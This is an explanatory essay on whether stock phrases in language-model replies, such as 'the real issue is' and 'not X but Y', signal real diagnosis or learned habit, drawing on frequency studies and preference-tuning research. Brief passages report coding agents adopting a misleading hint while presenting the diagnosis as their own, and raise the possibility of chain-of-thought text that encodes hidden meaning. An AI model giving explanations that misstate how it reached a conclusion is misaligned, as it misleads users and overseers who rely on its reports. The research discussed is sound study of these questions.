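# When an AI model says "the real issue is": diagnosis or figure of speech

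## What the phrases claim, and what it would mean for them to track a diagnosis

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often introduce an explanation with a stock phrase such as "the real issue is", "the root cause is", or "wait, I see the problem". Each phrase implies that the model has worked out what is wrong. The phrase may result from an actual diagnosis, or it may be a stylistic habit the model picked up in training that would have appeared even without a diagnosis.

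In an invented exchange, a user writes that her web page takes ten seconds to load, although she has already compressed the images. The model replies that the images were a reasonable guess, but "the real issue is" the database, which the page queries once for every item in a list. The model has seen only her short complaint, with no code or timings, but its reply reads as if an engineer had investigated the problem. One query per item is a common cause of slow pages, so the answer could easily be right, but the wording doesn't show whether it is.

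A *diagnostic phrase* announces the cause of a problem, as "the real issue is" does. A *contrast formula* rejects one description and replaces it with another, as in "it's not X, it's Y". A *correction marker*, such as "wait" or "actually", announces a change of mind during reasoning. These three kinds of wording overlap a good deal. *Negative parallelism*, an entry in tropes.fyi's online catalog of AI writing habits, includes the example "The real issue isn't technical. The real issue is organizational", which puts a diagnostic phrase inside a contrast formula. A developer complains on the blog slhck.info (2026) about "It's not what I thought it was, and here's the smoking gun", where a correction leads straight into a diagnosis. Both pages record what irritates their writers and contain no measurements, but they show which forms readers notice.

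The contrast formula is the best known of the three. *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* (Liebergall, 2026) reported that experts consider it a classic indicator of AI writing. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) traces it to a figure of classical rhetoric in which speakers correct what they have just said, and lists variants such as "Not only X, but Y" and "X? No. Y". The Roman rhetorician Quintilian, cited there, noted that a speaker who pretends to reconsider his words seems less calculating to a judge. People have long staged second thoughts as well as had real ones, so the human writing that models learn from contains both.

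The phrases also differ in what they describe. In the web-page exchange, the model describes a problem in the user's situation, which anyone with access to the page can check by timing the database. A correction marker usually concerns a fault in the model's own work, such as an arithmetic mistake three lines earlier. Readers can check for the mistake, but they can't see the other part of the claim, that the model has changed course internally. For coding agents (models that run programs and edit files over many steps), the same problem can be both kinds, because the model may have written the faulty code earlier.

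### How a model comes to write such a phrase

A language model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives about 3.5 English characters per token for the company's Claude models. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce "the real issue is" on one run and a plainer sentence on the next.

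*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares this process to solving a problem on a whiteboard while something wipes your memory every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word, so anything you want to carry forward has to go on the board. In the paper's notation, S is the text so far and M is the model, and each cycle turns S into S ⊕ M(S), which is the old text with one new token on the end. The board doesn't have to show everything that happened in the ten seconds, since you might do several sums in your head and write down only the result.

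The model's equivalent of sums in the head takes place in its *activations*, the numbers that the nodes of its neural network produce as they process the input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes neural networks as layers of connected nodes that turn the input into more and more abstract features. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to read information from the activations, such as the answer the model is about to give. If a diagnosis exists before the model has written it down, the activations are the place to look for it. But activations last for only one cycle, as Levy and colleagues stress, and the model has to rebuild them from the text each time.

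Training sets the probabilities in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of mostly human text. That text presumably includes engineers' reports that say "the root cause is" after days of investigation, and sales copy that says "the real issue is" without any investigation. To predict both kinds of text well, the model has to learn both uses of such phrases.

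A model fresh from pretraining continues documents and is poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes one such model continuing a line about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced the right name, followed by loosely related web text. A model that had gone through the later stages of training gave the name and the dates of the presidency, then stopped. Those later stages include *instruction tuning*, in which developers train the model further on examples of requests and good replies, and *preference tuning*. In preference tuning, people compare replies and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model (the *reward model*) to predict those judgments, then adjust the language model to produce replies with higher predicted scores. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style. It works on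 whole replies, so a phrase common in preferred replies can become more frequent whether or not it was the reason people preferred them.

Many recent models also write a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before the final answer. Most correction markers appear there. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference a chain of thought can make with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought wrongly answered "sugar cube" and gave a tidy line-by-line justification, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean.

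### Three questions about a named cause

When a model names a cause, a reader can ask whether the cause is correct, whether the model reached it by weighing evidence, and whether the phrase that introduced it adds any information. People often treat these as one question, but answering one helps very little in answering the others.

Correctness depends on whether the claim matches the facts, which in the web-page exchange means whether the database is what slows the page. "The real issue" also implies that there is only one, so a model can name a real fault and still be wrong to call it *the* cause. *RoboDx* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, could diagnose faulty robot software from a limited number of test measurements, without seeing the code. The model named the cause on 32 of 44 tasks with a single fault. On tasks with two faults, it named both on only 10 of 50,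 and its most common mistake was to name just one of them. The instructions did not mention that there might be two faults, so some of the gap may come from the setup.

A model can also give a correct answer without investigating. The model in the web-page exchange could be repeating the most common cause of slow pages, or a cause that someone else suggested. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for errors in AI agents, gave coding agents a bug report with a hint that pointed to a plausible but wrong cause. Some agents checked the hint against the code and formed their own hypotheses. Others adopted it, and one of these edited the function named in the hint even though its own findings contradicted the hint. A user who saw only that agent's final explanation could not easily have told that the diagnosis came from the prompt.

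Researchers therefore separate two qualities of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and none would meet a strict standard. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because someone who already understood the model's process would not need one. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe the process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests with different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

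Faithfulness and the weighing of evidence are closely related, but a model's answer can show one without the other. A model that says "this is usually the database" because it is going by what is usual has faithfully reported a guess. If a model compares several causes and then cites a reason that played no part in the comparison, it has weighed evidence but described the comparison inaccurately.

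The remaining question is whether the words "the real issue is" should make a reader more confident that the model has found the cause, if she knows nothing about how the model reached its answer and cannot check the database. An invented example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows how this differs from faithfulness. A system "explains" its answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. The highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers, so it is worthless as an explanation. Yet a user who trusts the answers with sensible-looking highlights will do better than one who ignores the highlights. A diagnostic phrase could likewise be useless as an account of the model's reasoning but still help the reader judge whether the model has found the cause.

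### Putting a number on the phrase

A phrase *tracks* a diagnosis if it is more likely to appear when the model has identified a cause than when it has not. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more likely. It is the share of replies containing the phrase when the model has identified a cause, divided by the share when it has not. If the ratio is 1, the phrase gives the reader no evidence about whether the model has identified a cause.

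The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model gives 100 replies to questions like the one about the slow page, and has isolated the cause in 50 of them. If the phrase appears in 60% of those 50 replies and 50% of the other 50, it appears in 30 and 25 replies respectively. A reader who sees the phrase should then raise her confidence that the model has isolated the cause from 50% to 30 out of 55, or about 55%. The phrase is close to useless to her because it is only 1.2 times as likely to appear when the model has isolated the cause as when it hasn't. If the phrase appeared in only 10% of the replies where the model hasn't isolated the cause, that would be 5 replies instead of 25. The phrase would then be 6 times as likely to appear when the model has isolated the cause, and her confidence should rise to 30 out of 35, or about 86%.

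| Phrase appears when the cause is isolated | Phrase appears when it is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance the cause is isolated, given the phrase (starting from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% |
| 6% | 1% | 6 | 86% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 40% |

A phrase that appears in 6% of replies with an isolated cause and 1% of the rest is as good a signal as one that appears in 60% and 10%. Counting how often models use a phrase therefore cannot show whether it tracks anything. The ratio of the first rate to the second can also fall below 1. If a model used confident wording mostly when it had little to go on, the phrase would be a mild warning that the cause had not been isolated.

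How far to trust the phrase also depends on how often the model isolates the cause overall. The odds after seeing the phrase equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio. If the model isolates the cause in 20% of replies, the odds before are 1 to 4, and a ratio of 6 raises them to 6 to 4, or a 60% probability. The phrase therefore deserves less trust on harder problems, even if the ratio stays the same.

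Measuring the ratio for a real model requires deciding what "isolated the cause" means. For software, *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) offers a demanding standard. It includes a prompt that tells a coding agent to reproduce the failure on demand, trace it back to the line where the program's state first goes wrong, and name the cause precisely enough to explain every step from there to the symptom. The agent must then make the fix at that line and confirm that related inputs work too. An observer can check most of this from a record of the agent's actions. A model can just as easily write "the real issue is" when a user asks why two of her colleagues don't get along, but there is no such procedure for that question.

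The comparison also has to be between similar replies. Suppose a model uses the phrase mostly on debugging questions, and also finds the cause more often on those questions than on others. The phrase would look informative across all its replies, but a reader who knows she asked a debugging question would learn nothing from it. If the explanation cites a line number and an error message, she can judge those directly, so the phrase helps her only if it adds information beyond them.

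### Three views of the phrase

One view is that the phrase is a habit the model learned in training and produces whether or not it has found anything. A second view is that the phrase reports a cause the model has already identified, either in its activations or earlier in its chain of thought. The third view is that the phrase affects the reasoning that follows, because writing "the real issue is" or "wait" changes which words are likely to come next.

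If the shaping view is right, the result depends on when you measure. Suppose writing "wait" leads a model to recheck its work and find a mistake. Replies containing "wait" will then end in a diagnosis more often, even though there was no diagnosis when the model wrote the word, so tracking would show up only in a measurement taken at the end of the reply. Levy and colleagues also suggest that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could serve the model as a code for something unrelated to its English meaning. They give the example of a program that computes a series of numbers, writes each one down with ten added, and subtracts the ten when it reads them back. The program works perfectly, but anyone who takes the written numbers at face value is misled. They present such a code as a possibility and do not test whether that sentence is one.

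These views can all be partly true of the same phrase, including the view that it is a habit. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes repeatedly noticing the same expressions in Claude's writing, such as "load-bearing" and "gated on". He found that many of them were existing technical terms, and he credits Claude with drawing on precise terminology from many communities. A formulaic phrase can still be informative if the model uses it selectively, just as a smoke alarm that always makes the same noise is informative because it is usually silent.

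## How often models use these phrases, compared with people

If models use a phrase far more often than people do in the same kind of writing, something besides the subject matter is probably the cause, which makes it more plausible that the phrase is a habit. Researchers have counted the contrast formula several times, and their results for models range from about a fifth of the human rate to more than six times that rate. Much of that spread may come from differences in what they counted and what they compared it with.

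### Counting a figure of speech

The usual measure is a rate, such as uses per 10,000 words. Boggia divides the model's rate in a genre (D) by the human rate in the same genre (H) and calls the ratio, D ÷ H, the *Epanorthosis Index*. It is 1 if the model uses the phrase as often as people do.

Comparisons between models and people should use the same genre, because how often people use the formula varies widely by genre. In Boggia's English samples, human writers used it 1.2 times per 10,000 words in encyclopedia articles and 17.2 times in argumentative essays. A model that wrote essays exactly as people do would seem to use the formula about 14 times as often as people do if its essays were compared with human encyclopedia articles.

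The Greek name for the figure, *epanorthosis*, means "a further straightening". Boggia's Latin example comes from Cicero's first speech against Catiline: "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." The French rhetorician Pierre Fontanier wrote in 1827 that speakers return to what they have said to strengthen, soften or retract it. Cicero returns to "lives" to strengthen his point. A diagnosis is usually a retraction, because it replaces a wrong cause with a right one. *Perché i chatbot sono fissati con* (July 2026), an article in the Italian online newspaper Il Post, opens with an everyday case, "It's not the heat, it's the humidity". It adds that the same wording can express antithesis, a plain contrast between two things, as when Dante describes leaves that are dark instead of green.

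A computer program can't easily tell these uses apart, because it searches for word patterns such as "not" followed by "but". Its *precision* is the share of its hits that are the figure, and its *recall* is the share of all instances of the figure that it finds. Boggia tested an Italian detector on 206 passages of about 150 words each, which two people had labeled by hand. Its recall was 0.52, so it missed almost half of the instances. Its precision was 0.82 on text by models and only 0.17 on text by people. His totals work out at 18 instances of the figure among 22 hits in the model text, and 5 among 29 in the human text. Most of the hits in the human text were ordinary contrasts, like "I'm not hungry, but I'll come". The task is hard for people too, as the two labelers agreed on only 66% of the candidates before they settled their differences.

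### Rates in seven genres

For his English measurement, Boggia took human texts from public sources, including Wikipedia articles, news reports, scientific abstracts, Conan Doyle's fiction, John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, speeches by Lincoln, Jefferson and others, and answers posted on Stack Exchange. He had three sizes of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) write short texts in the same genres, using prompts that never mentioned correction or any figure of speech. His program split all the texts into passages of a few hundred words and counted "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and "Not X. Y".

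| Genre | People (per 10,000 words) | Models (per 10,000 words) | Models ÷ people | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal question-and-answer | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argument | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

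To get the p-values, Boggia shuffled the labels "human" and "model" among the passages 5,000 times. Each p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that produced a gap as large as the real one. Only oratory and informal question-and-answer reach the customary threshold of 0.05, and models use the phrases more than people in one of these genres and less in the other. If models and people didn't differ in any genre, at least one of seven independent tests would still reach the threshold about 30% of the time. Boggia didn't correct for this, and he calls both results suggestive because neither would reach the threshold after a strict correction.

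The samples are also small. If the passages average 300 words, the models' 17 passages of oratory contain about 17 uses of the formula, and their 21 passages of informal question-and-answer contain about one. In oratory, only the larger models exceeded the human speakers' rate of 15. Sonnet's rate was 37 and Opus's was 46, while Haiku's was also 15. The human speakers lived in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so the comparison matches genre but not period. All three models come from one company's training process, so other companies' models could behave differently.

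Boggia did not validate the English version of the detector separately, so nobody knows its precision. If its precision differed between model and human text as much as the Italian version's did (0.82 against 0.17), removing the false hits would multiply every ratio in the table by almost five. The models' rate would then be about 11 times the human rate in oratory and about three-quarters of it in informal question-and-answer. False hits in the human answers could therefore explain most of the models' apparent shortage in question-and-answer.

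People on Stack Exchange ask why something doesn't work and other people tell them, so informal question-and-answer is the genre closest to diagnosis, where these phrases belong. The models show no overuse of the phrases there, with or without the adjustment.

### Short messages, essays and stories

A much larger test found similar results for everyday writing. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) gave 18 models from 11 developers 112 writing tasks, up to ten times each, which produced 19,928 texts. The tasks called for emails, workplace chat messages, social media posts and essays that did things such as decline a discount or report a delay. The researchers counted stock constructions, including "not X but Y", and compared each model's rate with the rate in a collection of human writing from before ChatGPT. A model scores 0 on a construction if its rate is at or below the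 human rate, and the score rises linearly to 100 at three times the human rate.

The median model scored 0 for "not X but Y" in email, chat and social posts, though as many as eight of the 18 models could overuse the formula without changing that median. In essays the median score was between 0 and 100, so the typical model used the formula more than people did, but less than three times as often. The method can detect large gaps. For em dashes, the lowest rate of any model in any of the four genres was twelve times the highest human rate. All three authors are affiliated with Slashy, which sells an AI email client and chooses among such models for its product. They have published the prompts, texts and scoring code, so others can check the counts.

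The highest figure comes from fiction. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) had models write 2,000 pieces each from creative-writing prompts posted on Reddit. They divided the frequency of each word or phrase by its frequency in human writing, including Reddit stories and old books from Project Gutenberg. Some models used sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often as people did. In Boggia's figures for fiction, Claude's rate was about half the human rate, although that gap could easily be chance.

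The choice of human writing for comparison could explain part of the disagreement. Roongta and colleagues used messages sent by employees of the energy company Enron for email, tweets from the time of Twitter's old character limit for social posts, and Discord messages from open-source software projects for workplace chat. None of these people were responding to the tasks that the models received. If the *SlopBench* pattern also matches ordinary contrasts, as Boggia's did in Italian, the human rates are too high, and the models' use of these phrases looks lower relative to people's than it is.

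Genre and length also affect how often these phrases appear. Many of the *SlopBench* tasks call for a short practical message, some as short as ten words, which leaves much less room than a speech or a story to present one description and then reject it.

The choice of models may matter most. Paech and colleagues found that overused phrases are similar within a family of models and differ between families. Their figure of 6.3 applies to "some models", while the *SlopBench* result describes the middle of a group of 18 models, some of them much newer. Companies also change how their models write. The Economist compared human and AI prose across 55,940 sentences. In a passage that the technology writer Gruber (2026) quotes, it reported that the hallmarks of AI prose aren't the ones people expect, partly because software updates have changed the style. The stage of training also matters. *Do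 LLMs write like humans?* (2024) found that instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 write less like humans than the versions without that training.

The two studies that separate genres agree more closely by genre than in their headline numbers. In both, the typical model uses the formula no more often than people do in informal everyday writing, but its rate relative to people is higher in essays or speeches. The formula may therefore deserve its bad reputation in persuasive writing but not in quick answers to practical questions. The evidence is still thin, because Boggia's samples are small and *SlopBench* reports only a band for essays.

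### Counts in published writing

Journalists and companies have mostly counted the formula in published text, where nobody knows how much a model wrote. Liebergall reported in April 2026 that the financial magazine Barron's had found "it's not X, it's Y" in 49 documents from large US companies in 2023, 100 in 2024 and 208 in 2025. Citizens Financial Group and Synopsys, the sources of two examples, told Barron's that their communications teams use AI assistance. The brokerage Schwab said a person had written its example without AI. Liebergall's article doesn't give the total number of documents for each year, so we can't calculate a rate.

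The most quoted ratio comes from Pangram, which sells a tool for detecting AI writing. According to Il Post, Pangram found that sentences of the form "not only X, but Y" were three times as common in writing done with AI tools as in human writing. The article doesn't explain which texts Pangram compared or how it counted, so readers can't tell whether the genres matched. "Not only X, but Y" is also milder than "it's not X, it's Y", because it adds to the first description without rejecting it.

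The best-documented count of published text comes from Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (August 2026), which sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the public web taken between January 2021 and July 2026. Its chart *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* tracks "negative parallelism", Pew's name for constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y". The rate rose from 0.87 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 to 2.72 in the second half of 2025, then fell to 2.36 in the first half of 2026. Pew describes this as a near tripling of something that is still fairly rare.

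The size of the increase depends heavily on the starting point. The rate had already reached 1.88 by the second half of 2023, and measured from then, the increase is about a quarter. The chart covers pages published after ChatGPT's release, and Pew Research Center notes that only about 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, so the chart presumably uses a small part of the sample. It also mixes human and AI writing, so the increase could come from models, from people who have picked up the habit from models, or from a change in what people publish.

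### Taking the formula out

Another way to test whether the contrast formula adds anything to an explanation is to see whether the model can give the same explanation without it. Boggia tried several methods of removing the formula, all on Italian text.

The simplest was an extra line in the prompt telling the model to write affirmatively and avoid the formula. The three Claude models wrote 72 texts, half of them with this line. With it, the rate fell from 39.6 to 10.9 per 10,000 words in speeches and from 56.9 to 17.2 in argumentative essays. In promotional text it fell from 32.3 to 16.8, a drop that chance could easily explain. Sonnet and Opus stopped using the formula, while Haiku roughly halved its use.

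He also trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. He used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. In the first attempt, he used 570 pairs of answers to train the adapter to prefer plain answers over emphatic ones, and the rate rose from 60.3 to 68.9. In the second, he trained it directly on 797 plain answers, and the rate fell from 75.4 to 1.7. The adapter's strength is adjustable, so it can be set to aim for the human rate instead of zero. At three-quarters strength, the rate in argumentative essays was 12.3, close to his estimate of about 12 for Italian writers. But the control is uneven, and at quarter strength the rate in promotional text rose from 68.5 to 96.0.

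Without training the model, Boggia cut the overall rate from 59.9 to 20.9 by generating six answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the fewest uses of the formula. How often an answer uses the formula therefore depends partly on chance.

Paech and colleagues built a program that removes phrases while a model is writing. When a banned pattern appears, the program goes back to the token where the pattern began, makes that token less likely, and has the model generate again from there. With one small model, Qwen3-4B, this eliminated "not X, but Y". In a separate experiment, they trained Gemma 3 12B to avoid between 2,000 and 8,000 overused words and phrases, which cut its use of them by 83% to 92%. Its score on a test of grade-school math barely changed, from 0.888 before training to between 0.876 and 0.889 after. But the phrases came from the model's fiction, where typical examples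 are "heart hammered ribs" and the character name Elara, so there was little reason to expect its arithmetic to depend on them.

Boggia did not measure whether his texts kept their content. He read some of the adapter's output and found it coherent, and he names a change in meaning as the adapter's main risk. That risk is serious for a diagnosis. If a model rewrites "The problem isn't the images, it's the database" as "The database is slow", the user still learns about the database but not that her own guess was wrong. These experiments compared only how often the formula appeared. Testing whether the formula is decoration would require comparing the causes named before and after its removal.

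### The diagnostic phrases themselves

None of these figures include "the real issue is" or "the root cause is". *SlopBench* lists constructions such as "reach out", "circle back" and "do not hesitate", but none that introduce a cause.

The contrast formula is a reasonable stand-in for diagnostic phrases for some purposes. The two overlap, and both can suggest that the writer has looked past the obvious answer. The experiments with the contrast formula show that a model's use of set wording can depend on the genre, a single line of instruction, and chance. The same may well be true of diagnostic phrases.

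Evidence on the contrast formula can't supply a rate for these phrases, though. Models use the formula more than people in some genres and less in others, so there is no single ratio to apply. Many contrasts also have nothing to do with causes. In one of Il Post's examples, a chatbot tells a traveler that Paris is not only the city of love but one of Europe's most important capitals. And engineers may use "root cause" constantly in failure reports, so a model that used the term exactly as they do would seem to overuse it when compared with news articles or novels.

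A proper count would start with troubleshooting questions that people answered before ChatGPT. Models would answer the same questions, and readers would check each use of a diagnostic phrase by hand in both sets of answers. This would show whether models use the phrases more often than people do. To learn whether the phrases reflect a diagnosis, researchers would also have to record which answers came from a model that had isolated the cause.

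Even without that record, a very high count would limit how strongly the phrase could indicate a diagnosis. Suppose the model had isolated the cause in 50 of 100 replies, and "the real issue is" appeared in 90 of the 100. At least 40 of those 90 would have to be among the 50 replies without a diagnosis. The phrase would then appear in at least 80% of the replies without a diagnosis, so its likelihood ratio could be no higher than 1.25. If the phrase appeared in only 10 of the 100 replies, the count would set no such limit, because all 10 could be replies where the model had isolated the cause.

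## The view that the phrase is a habit learned in training

Counting how often models use a phrase can show that they overuse it, but not why. According to the habit view, training explains the overuse, and a model can use the phrase without having found the cause of anything. Models first learn the phrase from human text. Preference tuning then makes it more common because people like how it sounds, and developers entrench it when they reuse the model's replies as training data.

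### What human text supplies

Boggia names copywriting, motivational posts and landing pages as likely pretraining sources of the contrast formula, with examples such as "We do not sell products. We build experiences." The writer of that line had not ruled anything out. A model trained on many such lines learns that the formula makes a sentence sound decisive, whatever the facts are. Boggia calls this influence plausible but says he has not measured it.

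Pretraining alone should leave a model fairly close to the human rate, because a model that predicts human text well will use each phrase about as often as people do. Comparisons of models before and after the later training stages support this. For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, researchers gave models 500 words of human text, asked for the next 500, and compared 66 features of grammar and style. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "revealing a deeper problem", two to five times as often as people did, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "optimization", 1.5 to 2 times as often. Llama's base versions, which have had only pretraining, came closer to human style. The gaps persisted in larger models. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports a similar advantage for base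 models on a separate benchmark in English and Czech.

These comparisons show that most of the stylistic drift happens after pretraining, but they can't show which later stage caused it. Llama's "instruct" versions, for example, have gone through both instruction tuning and preference tuning. The features compared are also broad grammatical categories, so a specific phrase such as "the real issue is" could follow a different pattern.

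### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Preference tuning balances two aims. Developers want replies that earn a high reward, but they also penalize the model for moving away from the version they started with. Without the penalty, the model could end up repeating whatever the reward model happens to score highest. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty, and the best balance between reward and penalty has an exact solution:

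new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. To apply the formula, you multiply each answer's original probability by its factor, then rescale the results so they add up to 1. When β is small, even small differences in reward change the probabilities a great deal, and increasing β keeps the model closer to the original.

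*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common form of preference tuning, trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes DPO as increasing the preference for one answer over another, relative to a frozen reference model. The "original probability" in the formula comes from that frozen model.

Suppose "the real issue is" appears in 5% of a model's answers to some question. Answers with the phrase receive an extra reward of 0.2, β is 0.1, and the answers are otherwise equal. This multiplies the weight of answers with the phrase by exp(0.2 ÷ 0.1), or about 7.4. For every 100 original answers, the 5 with the phrase then count as 37, and the other 95 count as 95. The phrase's share rises to 37 out of 132, or about 28%. If β were 0.05, the share would be about 74%, and if it were 0.2, about 13%.

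An extra reward of 0.2 represents a very mild preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula connecting rewards to choices, the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the probability that a rater chooses one reply over another is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first reply's reward minus the second's. With d = 0.2, the rater chooses the reply with the phrase 55% of the time. Few raters would notice this preference in themselves, but it is enough to raise the share of answers containing the phrase from 5% to 28%.

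The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and real training may stop well short of it. The formula also treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same weights to answer every question, so training on one question can change its answers to others.

### What raters and reward models favor

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Juzek and Zina Ward looked for such a mild preference in people. They first had two versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The instruction-tuned version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of those were also significantly more frequent in its text than in the original human abstracts. The largest percentage increases are based on very few uses by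 the base version, and some words on the list, such as "radar", are probably there only because of the topics of the texts.

Juzek and Ward then imitated the work of human raters. They had the instruction-tuned model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts, and picked 30 pairs of similar length, with many of the overused words in one version and few in the other. They recruited 400 people in countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% favored the version with more of the overused words.

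Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference rate of 52.4% corresponds to an extra reward of about 0.1. With β at 0.1, that would raise a feature from 5% of answers to about 12%. But the abstracts in each pair differed in many words, so the effect of any single word would be smaller. When the word-heavy version contained "nuanced", people chose that version only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because they recognized "nuanced" as an AI word. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after the experiment and say it needs more data.

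Reward models can exaggerate raters' preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite replies to amplify each feature, then compared the reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people. Across all five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted in more than half.

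Some of this may have come from the training data. When only one reply in a pair contained jargon, human raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, close to the 55% in the invented example. Bharadwaj and colleagues partly reversed the effect by training reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated reply lost, which cut the rate of conflict to 32.5%. They didn't test diagnostic phrases, but "root cause" is a technical term that can suggest expertise without adding information, which is their concern about jargon.

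Two later studies are more relevant to diagnosis, because they test wording that replaces one claim with another. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y". Five reward models scored answers containing the formula against versions with the same content but the order reversed, "Y, not X". On uses that the researchers judged correct but unneeded, three of the five models scored the original order higher in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that were not ties. A fourth favored the original order less strongly, and the fifth favored the reversed order.

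In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) examined English contrasts, mainly the phrase "X rather than Y". Using four public collections of rated replies, they estimated how much a phrase changed the odds that a reply won, after adjusting for length. An odds ratio of 1 means the phrase made no difference.

| Phrase in the reply | UltraFeedback (AI judge) | Tülu 3 (AI judge) | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) |
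|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rather than" | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| "not only X but Y" | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.41 | 1.13 |
| "not X but Y" | 0.94 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 1.25 |

An odds ratio of 1.24 corresponds to an extra reward of about 0.2, so the preference in the invented example is a realistic size. The table doesn't show that raters liked the words themselves, because replies with these phrases may differ in other ways that raters reward. The AI judges favored "not only X but Y", which adds to a claim, but disfavored "not X but Y", which corrects one.

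To isolate the effect of the wording, Zamaraeva and colleagues took sentences from research papers and deleted the clause that began with "rather than". Four reward models usually scored the full sentence higher. A replacement clause of the same length with no contrast produced most of the same gain, so much of it came from having more text. But the original sentence still scored higher than the version with the replacement about 70% of the time. Each sentence had only one replacement clause, so the content of that clause could account for some of the difference.

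Instructions can also affect wording. In one of the four collections, the developers randomly assigned instructions such as "be helpful" or "be honest" to the models that wrote the replies. Models told to be honest had 34% higher odds of using the correction "not X but Y" than models told to be helpful, and 32% lower odds of using "not only X but Y". The questions and models were comparable, so the instruction caused the differences. The models were from 2023, and the instruction may have changed what they said as well as how they said it.

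### Following the formula through training

If preference tuning amplifies the contrast formula, the formula should become more common from one training stage to the next. Peng and colleagues measured 12 versions of openly available models from five families. The Mandarin formula became more common between pretraining and *supervised fine-tuning*, the method behind instruction tuning, in all five families. It became more common again in both families that had a version trained by DPO.

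Zamaraeva and colleagues did not find this pattern in English. They had Tülu 3, an openly documented model, write research papers after each of its later training stages. For papers based on recent abstracts, the model used "rather than" 0.44 times per 1,000 words after supervised fine-tuning and 0.21 times after the final stage. The counts were small, but they do not suggest that preference tuning added the phrase. Peng and colleagues did find a rise after DPO in two model families, one of which was Tülu 3, so the result may depend on the language, the phrase or the task.

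The open models also don't overuse the formula the way commercial models do. Ten of the 12 versions that Peng and colleagues tested used the Mandarin formula at less than half the lowest commercial rate per character, and less often than people. Five commercial models used it between 2.5 and 9.2 times as often as people, although the people were answering different questions. Zamaraeva and colleagues found a similar split between OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, from 2024, used "rather than" 0.08 times per 1,000 words in papers based on 2019 abstracts, slightly less than the original human papers, while GPT-6-sol used it 1.98 times. So preference tuning by itself doesn't produce the habit. If training is responsible, the cause must be something particular to how newer commercial models are trained, which companies mostly keep private.

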